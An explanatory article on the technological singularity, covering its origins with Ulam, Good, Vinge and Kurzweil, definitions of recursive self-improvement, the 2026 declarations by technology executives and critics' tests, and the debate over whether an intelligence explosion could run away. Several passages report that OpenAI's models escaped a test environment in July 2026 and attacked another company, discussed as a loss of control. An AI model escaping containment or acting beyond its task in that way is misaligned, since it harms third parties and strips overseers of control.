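# The technological singularity: speculation or testable milestone, and why scales of AI progress leave it out

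## What do people mean by the singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. In most versions the cause is artificial intelligence (AI) that improves itself, or builds better AI, with little human help. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea. In 2026 several heads of AI companies announced that the singularity had begun. Some people use the word for a process inside AI research, others for a limit on what humans can foresee, and others for a period of very rapid change across all technology. Whether anyone could confirm or refute such an announcement depends on which meaning the speaker intends.

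### Origin of the word

*The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), traces the word "singularity" to mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity grows beyond any finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Astrophysicists then borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole.

The first known use of "singularity" for technology is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the mathematician, who died in 1957, by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. He did not put the sentence in quotation marks, date the conversation or say which of them chose the word. Kurzweil nevertheless prints the sentence as von Neumann's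 own speech. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, is more careful and calls it a paraphrase. He adds that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not of minds greater than human.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known mechanism in 1965. In a passage that Vinge reprints, he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that people would need to invent nothing after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent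 Machine*, he expects ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, but declines to guess on what principles.

Later writers called this process the "singularity". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treat "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" as names for the same chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. That is a higher standard than Good's, which required a machine to surpass only the cleverest individual.

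Vinge himself meant something different. His 1993 paper, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, defines the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The creation of greater-than-human intelligence brings it about, and Vinge allows several routes. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network and its users might do so together. People might also join themselves so closely to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. In each case, humans can no longer foresee what happens next, because more intelligent minds are driving events. He reports that science-fiction writers ran into this problem early, as "an opaque wall across the future". He considers superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he writes, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly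 absorbed. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) still identified the transition with creativity and intellect that surpass those of present-day humans.

Kurzweil uses the term for a period, rather than a moment, when technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this change to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into advancing it, so it improves faster. He applies this law to all information technology and sees AI as one of several strands. In his account, people also merge with their machines, so the world afterwards is "still human", whereas Vinge calls what follows the post-human era.

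Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, divided the discussion into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: accelerating change, the event horizon (the surface of a black hole, from behind which no light escapes) and the intelligence explosion. LessWrong, a forum and reference site, matches them to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. The schools conflict. In its strong form, accelerating change means that technology follows smooth curves from which one can predict the future, while Vinge expects prediction to fail. Someone could hold both views only by applying them to different things, for instance by forecasting the price of computing but not what superhuman minds would do with it.

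The original texts also mix these ideas. Vinge opens with Kurzweil's subject, the acceleration of technology in general, and he also expects superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones at ever shorter intervals, as in Good's loop.

### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though authors disagree on the exact threshold. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. The philosopher David Chalmers requires it to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) collects many of the competing definitions from 28 publications since 1965 and finds that most terms are never used again after they are coined.

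Vinge separates "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. Speed alone may not be enough to produce the strong form. He asks whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

In Good's version, a machine that is already superintelligent starts the loop. Later authors start it with less capable systems. Muehlhauser and Salamon begin with human-level AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose 2025 paper Cunningham includes, begin with AI that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, though it might fall well short of AGI at other kinds of work. Vinge treats the arrival of superintelligence as the singularity itself, with AGI as a brief stage before it if AI is the route. Kurzweil treats human-level machines as one point on a longer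 curve, with much of the later improvement made by people whose intelligence has been increased by technology.

Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, and it drives Good's intelligence explosion. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. This fits Good's account well but Vinge's less well, since two of Vinge's routes to the singularity involve enhancing human beings.

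Authors also disagree about how much feedback earns the name. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, surveyed the usage in a staff note that does not necessarily give METR's view as a whole. They found three uses:

- any feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models, which is how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk use the term;
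- feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, so that its percentage rate keeps rising (they cite Lambert);
- development that is fully autonomous, as Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic define it.

Whether it already exists depends on which definition is used. An engineer who uses an AI coding assistant to write training software for the next model meets the loosest definition. Favaro and Clark require a system that designs and develops its own successor, and they wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Clark used more than one sense that month. Cunningham quotes a newsletter in which Clark describes both a "maximalist" version, much like the one in his paper with Favaro, and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories.

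A self-improvement loop can also be fully automatic without accelerating. It might slow down because each improvement is harder than the last, while a loop that still involves people might speed up for years. The METR researchers therefore dropped "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

Zhang and colleagues use a scheme from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that separates programs that only change their own code, those that get better at their task by a fixed method, and those that get better at improving themselves. Only the third kind could keep building on its own gains without a built-in limit, and they judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached it.

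### Exponential growth and singular growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it keeps doubling in equal times. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads that double every few days. When they cover a little under 1 percent of a lake, they are about seven doublings away from covering all of it. An owner who leaves on holiday at that stage returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead, although the lily pads kept doubling at the same rate. An exponential curve has no special point, since the "knee" where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the chart, and the curve has a finite value at every date.

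Singular growth has a special point, a finite date at which the model gives an infinite value. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time approaches two years but never reaches it, so infinitely many doublings fit before the end of the second year, when the model's value becomes infinite. This is the curve 1/x again, with x as the time remaining, because the quantity doubles whenever the remaining time halves.

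Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity. If the doublings take one year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the doubling time still shrinks towards zero, but the total time grows without limit. The hundredth doubling ends after about 5.2 years and the thousandth after about 7.5. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whom Cunningham quotes, call this a "Type I" growth explosion and use "Type II" for infinite output in finite time. Both are super-exponential, but only Type II contains a mathematical singularity.

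By this standard Kurzweil's singularity is not a mathematical one. He claims "double" exponential growth for computing, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but says that rates will remain finite and that there will be no discontinuity. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", which, taken literally, would mean constant doubling times and no singular date. Good's word "explosion" fits either type. Since no real machine can have infinite capability, a singular date in a model is best read as a date by which the model must stop being true.

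### What would make it testable

A staged scale is a published scheme that divides AI progress into ordered stages that outsiders can check, so that companies, forecasters and governments can attach expectations or safeguards to them. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra's milestones, which appear in Cunningham's survey, are a small example. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can only just keep up some production without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the machines would slow the work more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise productivity. The stages are clearly ordered but awkward to check, because nobody will empty an industry of its workers as a test, so a judge would have to estimate.

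A testable milestone is an event for which people could agree on whether it had happened, even if they disagreed about what it meant. It needs a quantity, a threshold for that quantity, a procedure for measuring it, and a judge whom both sides accept. The judge must be able to reach a verdict in time for people to act on it.

Some definitions of the singularity come close to being testable milestones. The economist William Nordhaus defines it as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, according to Cunningham. Statistical offices could check this using national accounts, although their figures arrive after the growth has happened. But the threshold is open to dispute. Robin Hanson, another economist in the same survey, reserves the word for a far more drastic change, after which the world economy would double in between a week and a month.

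The original statements of the three meanings do less well.

| Test | Intelligence explosion | Limit to prediction | Accelerating change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Partly: intelligence, but with no unit | Fails | Passes: for example, computing power per dollar |
| Threshold | Partly: for the first machine, not for the explosion | Partly: for superhuman intellect, not for lost foresight | Fails: "essentially vertical" is not a rate |
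| Procedure | Fails | Fails | Partly: for prices, not for "paradigm shifts" |
| Judge | Fails | Fails | Fails: Kurzweil names none |
| Verdict in time | Depends on the speed of the loop | Fails: forecasts must go wrong first | Fails: no threshold, so no date for a ruling |

The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on what we can call the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. If a generation takes a year, a committee can meet and publish before the next system arrives. If it takes hours, the whole process could be over before anyone has checked the first result. Vinge suspected that the triggering event would surprise even the researchers who caused it.

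The limit to prediction is the hardest of the three meanings to make testable. Forecasters can measure their success by calibration, the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. A sudden collapse in calibration among good forecasters would be worth noticing, but a war or a pandemic could also cause one. Vinge suggested watching for symptoms such as the automation of increasingly high-level work and the faster spread of ideas. He wrote that radical ideas had once taken decades to become commonplace and now seemed to take about eighteen months, but conceded that the change might only reflect his own failing imagination.

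Good's loop is easier to study, because researchers can try to measure its parts one at a time. The METR researchers do this with a model that splits the overall feedback into separate effects. They are least sure how much a more capable AI model speeds up algorithmic progress (improvement in the methods for building AI), which is the effect that matters most to Good's argument.

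## Had it begun in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, several heads of technology companies said that the singularity had begun or was close, and a number of researchers replied that it had not. Both groups were looking at the same events. AI systems had solved open problems in mathematics, companies were releasing new models every couple of months, and in July OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company. The two groups disagreed mostly because they had different criteria for a singularity.

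### The declarations

Shivam's *AI singularity explained* gives the dates of the first four statements below. The last statement comes from *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026), a report published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Test implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia | AGI has in effect arrived | Human-level competence, for AGI only |
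| 20 May | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | We stand "in the foothills of the singularity" | Speed: the steep part is still to come |
| 22 July | Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | "We are in the Singularity" | None stated |
| 25 July | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Fast and broad change |
| 31 July | Musk | AI already surpasses people in many ways | Competence, at many things |

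Musk's first post came three days before Altman's podcast interview, although some reports described him as agreeing with Altman. Musk was replying to a post about recent advances in AI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Huang later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, so he evidently did not think reaching AGI was enough for a singularity.

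Altman gave no test on the podcast for whether the singularity had begun. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes his claim as being about technology that can improve itself, but he doesn't mention self-improvement in the remarks it quotes. According to 凤凰网, he estimated that AI could already automate 30 to 40 percent of the work people do.

Altman had been more precise about the mechanism a year earlier, in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). He called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code with no human help. He was no more cautious about the date. The essay opens with the claim that "we are past the event horizon", which he repeated in substance on the podcast thirteen months later.

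In the essay, the singularity happens "bit by bit" as people get used to one wonder after another, and Altman expected family life in the 2030s to go on much as before. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that on this view each new capability can count as a further sign that the change has come. It is hard to think of any evidence against it, because a gentle singularity is consistent with both ordinary-looking and astonishing years. Altman did include one idea that could be checked, writing that the rate of progress would be "quite different" if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month, but he did not make this his test.

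### The tests that critics applied

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy rejected speed as a criterion: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Releases had become more frequent. Shivam cites Forbes figures in which the gap between Anthropic's leading models shrinks from 444 days to 186, then to 73, and averages about 60 during 2026. But companies decide when to give a model a new name, so shorter gaps need not mean that capability is growing faster.

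Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, judged the question by whether AI was doing AI research. He said the singularity had not arrived and that Altman did not believe it had either, since Altman had recently expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Altman contradicted himself only if he shares Russell's test, and *The Gentle Singularity* had set a less demanding one.

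The philosopher Nick Bostrom also looked for recursive self-improvement and saw only its "first stirrings". He thought that current systems lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. The Week quotes him comparing them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter raised a similar objection in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). But self-improvement may not require continual learning. A model that learns nothing after training could still help design a better successor, and the improvement would then take place between models instead of within one.

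Jon Crowcroft, who studies communications systems at the University of Cambridge, conceded more of the facts. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he accepted that the point at which AI does most of the work of improving AI is "slowly arriving", but he saw nothing special in it, since people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. With those earlier tools, though, people still chose what to make next. If AI chose the research directions as well as doing the coding, the comparison would be much weaker.

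James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, took loss of control as the test. He agreed with Altman, citing the July breach as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, a research and advisory firm, replied that OpenAI could still shut the models down. Jackson also wanted to see AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, whereas these models had been pursuing a task that people gave them. But OpenAI had to know there was a problem before it could respond by shutting the models down, and TechCentral (2026), a South African technology news site, points out that the company took days to identify the intruder as its own system.

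The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity", so he tried several definitions himself in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He found no age of abundance, no merging of people with machines through brain implants, no technology that people could not switch off and no general loss of the ability to predict the future. For Good's definition, which requires a machine that far surpasses any human at everything, Marcus compared current AI with ten expert tasks from a bet he had made, including writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and legal briefs with no invented cases. By his count, AI could do two at most.

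Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, also required competence at every cognitive task, and noted that systems good at code and proofs were still poor at common sense. Musk had claimed only that AI surpassed people "in many ways", which is too weak to show when a singularity began, since machines have beaten people at some tasks for decades. But an intelligence explosion may not require competence at everything. A system that could replace AI researchers might start Good's loop even if it couldn't write a decent screenplay.

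### One yardstick and two verdicts

TechCentral asked Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at Bridge Capital, and Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, whether the singularity had begun. Both said the sign to look for was recursive self-improvement. Sidley concluded that the singularity had begun, while Rosman "would not confidently say" so.

Sidley's main evidence was a forecast that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would design and write its own next version, with human oversight "only at the edges". Claude already wrote most of Anthropic's code, but TechCentral notes that designing a model also means choosing its architecture and training data, and deciding how to evaluate it and make it behave as intended. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June paper by Favaro and Clark, says that AI cannot yet develop its successor alone. This part of the disagreement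 is factual, and Anthropic's internal records could settle much of it by showing who made those decisions for the latest model.

Even if both men saw the records and agreed that Claude had made half of the decisions, they might still reach opposite conclusions. They share a measure, but neither has said how much is enough, and more data would not settle that. Sidley counts the start of the loop: "It's still spiky, but it has started." Rosman would call a material speed-up in the creation of better AI "an important step" towards the singularity, which implies that the singularity itself comes later, when progress becomes difficult to predict or control.

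Rosman also doubted that outsiders would see the evidence in time, because the companies hold much of it and the public depends on what they disclose. Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test advanced models before release. TechCentral notes that such tests would not show how much of a new model the previous one had built.

### Whether anyone could tell from inside

Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. A traveller who drifts across the event horizon can never come back, yet everything seems the same as before. If he is right, the normality of daily life is no evidence for or against the crossing having happened.

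A traveller falling into a black hole would feel nothing as she crossed the horizon, but she could calculate when she crossed it if she knew the black hole's mass and her distance from it, because physicists have a theory of where the horizon lies. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, which would specify what to measure and the value beyond which people could no longer turn back. Without one, people could prove they had passed that point only by trying to turn back and failing.

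Seth argued, for a different reason, that people will recognize the singularity only in hindsight. From any point on an exponential curve, the part ahead looks impossibly steep and the part behind looks flat. People would therefore feel they were at a turning point at any date, so the feeling is not evidence that they are at one. Altman had used the same image in *The Gentle Singularity* to reassure readers that the singularity would feel manageable, writing that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

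Seth is right that exponential growth has no special point, but this depends on the doubling time staying constant. If doublings become shorter, someone in the middle of the process can detect the change by timing them.

Such an observer could not easily tell where the acceleration leads. The two accelerating processes described earlier are identical for the first eighteen months, with one doubling that takes a year and another that takes half a year, yet one reaches infinity after two years and the other never does. The first clear difference comes when the third doubling takes three months in the singular model instead of four, which leaves only three months to act. Errors in real measurements would make it take even longer to tell the two apart.

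If the milestone were the crossing itself, judges would therefore have to guess or rule too late to be useful. They could still rule on the conditions that a singularity requires. Bostrom thought the crossing might be invisible from inside, but he still argued that current systems fell short because they lacked continual learning, which he considered necessary. His argument depends on whether it really is necessary, and researchers can investigate that without knowing where the horizon is.

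### November's proofs and the new declarations

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had developed it with Claude. Two days later Musk declared that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" and welcomed everyone to the singularity, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. They were repeating the summer's argument about whether brilliance in some fields is enough.

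Others used different criteria. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concluded that AI had crossed "the threshold" but that this was not a "post-human Singularity", since people still chose the problems and supplied the first strategies. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, looked for a loop in which AI produces new knowledge, some of which is used to build better AI, and he thought this loop was already running.

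The proof itself caused far less dispute. Alpöge had written it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and it ran to 17 million lines. Within a day came the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The volunteers used four criteria:

- the formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, was correct;
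- the code compiled without errors;
- the theorem that Alpöge had proved was exactly that statement;
- several independent programs accepted the proof as valid.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, moves more slowly. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). In December it had not decided whether to award the prize. A person can be confident that the hypothesis is true without being able to explain why. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the mathematician James Maynard as noting that no human yet fully understood the proof.

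Other results cited that autumn had been verified to different degrees. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that OpenAI had formalized in Lean its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Anthropic and OpenAI each released Lean proofs that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, differ. Only AI readers had checked whether Anthropic's formal statements matched the conjecture as mathematicians understand it, so no human had checked the first of the four criteria above. VentureBeat reported that a theory of quantum gravity that a Stanford physicist developed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra remained unverified and contested.

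Yudkowsky thought the Riemann proof mattered because people had for decades named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. In a post reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should make AI good at anything with a definite test, including building better AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* allows for this, but also for the possibility that the skill barely extends beyond mathematics and coding. Although the people who named the sign had agreed on what would count as a proof, they had not agreed on what a proof would show about AI.

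Yudkowsky added that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a solution in 2035. Vinge's version of the singularity predicts this kind of surprise, but one miss is weak evidence about calibration, which can only be judged over many forecasts.

Bauschard's loop needs a different kind of evidence. His best example is an OpenAI proof from October that lowers the known upper bound on the number of operations needed for matrix multiplication, the basic operation of modern AI. Independent mathematicians have written up and extended the argument. But the result describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become very large, and does not by itself make any training run cheaper. To show that the loop is running, someone would have to trace a discovery made by AI into a later model and measure how much it helped.

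## Does the argument for a runaway hold?

People made the case for an intelligence explosion long before AI could do any useful AI research. Some critics reply that machines will never match human intelligence, or that intelligence is not a single quantity that could explode. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets both objections aside for the sake of argument. He doubts that machines would keep improving for long enough, and fast enough, to far surpass people.

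### Good's inference and Chalmers's premises

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good inferred that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, adds a step that Good left out. If people built the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine people can build. Because it designs machines better than people do, it can build one better than their best, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

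This shows that each machine could be better than the last, but not by how much. Chalmers gives the example of gains that keep halving, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5. However long that continues, no machine is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. If every gain were 10 percent, the machines would be more than a hundred times better than the first after 49 gains.

Chalmers sets out the full argument as three premises:

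- before long there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human;
- soon after that there will be "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human;
- soon after that there will be "AI++", or superintelligence.

He allows "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also has the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate prevention.

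To support the first premise, he argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it too. He also thinks the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Simulating a brain more accurately would not make it cleverer, but people can usually improve a learning algorithm and run it for longer.

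The third premise is the hardest to support. It relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, the gains do not shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers gives only brief evidence for it. He suggests that a 10 percent rise in ability would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

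Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it cannot show that the gains would last. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so a more intelligent person is not always a better designer.

Chalmers has a good answer to the point about design ability, because his argument needs only an ability that reinforces itself, not a notion of general intelligence. If good programmers can build systems that program better still, programming ability would explode, along with any other ability that rises with it. Scientific reasoning might be one, but he considers it an open question which abilities would rise. He has only a partial answer on whether the gains would last. He replies that the thesis need only hold for as many generations as it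 takes to reach superintelligence, but forty-nine generations is still a long way to extrapolate from Turing.

### Bostrom's account of speed

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* offers a simple model of how fast the gains would come. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes the model as

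dI/dt = O / R

where I is intelligence, t is time, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance.

At first, people supply the effort. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes a "crossover" after which much of the effort comes from the AI itself. From then on, O rises with I, and the outcome depends on how R changes. The table assumes that O is proportional to I.

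| Recalcitrance | Growth rate dI/dt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | Proportional to I squared | Faster than exponential |
| Stays constant | Proportional to I | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | Constant | Linear |
| Rises as I squared | Proportional to 1/I | Slower and slower |

Bostrom models an intelligence explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls. By Thorstad's figures, intelligence in that model first doubles after 7.5 months, has multiplied by a thousand before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Benthall points out that Bostrom does not consider that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence, which could happen because a system makes the easy improvements first and then has to search longer for each new one. Since Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities, nobody can measure recalcitrance directly, and both sides argue from the history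 of other technologies.

### Do ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The fish near the surface go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, each billion dollars spent on drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by US regulators. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one.

The fullest evidence comes from the economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers.

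"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its best example. This is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The paper treats this growth as steady from 1971 to 2014, at about 35 percent a year. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8 percent a year. The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. The most conservative measure gives a factor of 8. Counting only Intel and its rival AMD gives a factor of 352, but that figure is less representative because Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

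Research productivity also fell by about 5 percent a year in work on seed yields, and it fell in more than 85 percent of the firms sampled. Across the US economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Thorstad expects AI research to follow the same pattern, whether humans or AI systems do it. AI researchers might learn faster and remember more than human ones, but they too would have fewer easy discoveries left to make.

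Falling productivity does not by itself rule out a runaway, however. Chips kept improving at the same rate because research effort grew fast enough to compensate, and in an intelligence explosion the technology itself would supply the extra effort. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grows about three-million-fold in 43 years, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace grew only 18-fold. Chips do not do research, so these figures are not evidence that chips could have started a runaway. Whether a technology that does research could start one depends on how fast the research gets harder compared with how fast the improved technology adds to the research effort.

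Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes this comparison for AI software. From several datasets, they estimate that the computing power needed to train or run a language model of a given ability halves about every six months. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In their model, AI able to do all the research would therefore overcome diminishing returns and make progress accelerate.

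Eth and Davidson approximate research effort by the number of human researchers. But the computing power available for experiments also grew in the past, while in their scenario it stays fixed. If past progress owed much to bigger experiments, researchers alone would achieve less than the estimate implies. Improvements also run out in some areas. Eth and Davidson cite a study of algorithms in general, in which close to half of the families had seen almost no gain in efficiency on very large problems over several decades.

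### The choice of unit

Bostrom bases his assumption of falling recalcitrance on Moore's law. He imagines a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months while optimization power stays roughly constant. After each doubling, the same effort adds twice as much capacity as before, so the effort needed per unit of added capacity falls as 1/I, where I is the system's current capacity. Thorstad answers with figures from Bloom and colleagues, which show that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold.

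This correction is too small to reverse Bostrom's conclusion. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, but it added about three million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor had fallen more than 100,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* raises a similar objection to Bloom and colleagues' paper, calling it odd to treat exponential growth as the baseline and say ideas are "harder" to find when that growth takes more people to sustain. They partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

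Thorstad's stronger objection is that transistor counts don't measure intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence rises by one fixed step with each doubling of transistors, then the effort per step has risen 18-fold, and recalcitrance is rising after all.

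But some of those straight lines depend on the scale. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Chalmers recognizes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, such as the logarithm of the first. He limits the argument to measures that agree well enough with people's intuitions, but people with different intuitions could then reach different conclusions.

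A safer milestone would measure something the loop depends on, such as how long a given piece of AI research takes. Two judges could agree that the work took half as long even if they disagreed about whether the AI had become twice as intelligent.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Even with plenty of good ideas left, one slow step can hold back the whole process. Cutting the time for nine-tenths of a job to zero makes the whole job only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Thorstad takes this point from the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones.

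Suppose a new AI system takes ten months to produce, nine for research and one for a training run that nobody can shorten. If AI did the research instantly, each new system would still take one month. Progress would be ten times faster, which might be enough to transform the world, but nothing in the process would make it accelerate further.

Forethought defines a software intelligence explosion as one in which AI improves through better software alone while the stock of chips stays fixed. Eth and Davidson consider two bottlenecks. A huge population of AI researchers would have to share those chips for experiments, and each new generation of AI might take months to train. But better algorithms have repeatedly made experiments and training runs more efficient, they argue, so the same chips could run more experiments and training could take less time as the software improved. They expect the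 bottlenecks to slow progress but think an explosion could still plausibly happen, with dramatically more advanced systems arriving within months.

Developers cannot use the same efficiency gain both to shorten training and to improve the model. Eth and Davidson note that a more efficient training method can produce an equally good model more cheaply or a better model at the same cost. If efficiency doubled, a company could cut a four-month training run to two months and get a model no better than the last, or it could train a better model in the same four months. A runaway requires efficiency to rise fast enough to do both with each new generation of models.

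Some improvements avoid this trade-off because they don't require training a model from scratch. Better prompts, fine-tuning and tools built around a finished model can each improve performance on some tasks more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. These improvements could keep the loop going between training runs, but it's unknown for how long, since they too might run into diminishing returns.

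Physical limits are harder to dispute, but they are less relevant to whether a runaway could begin. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that densely packed chips overheat and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but sees little reason to think that the human brain is close to them. If he is right, machines could far surpass people before reaching those limits. A software intelligence explosion would also not need new factories, though the chips it ran on would eventually limit it.

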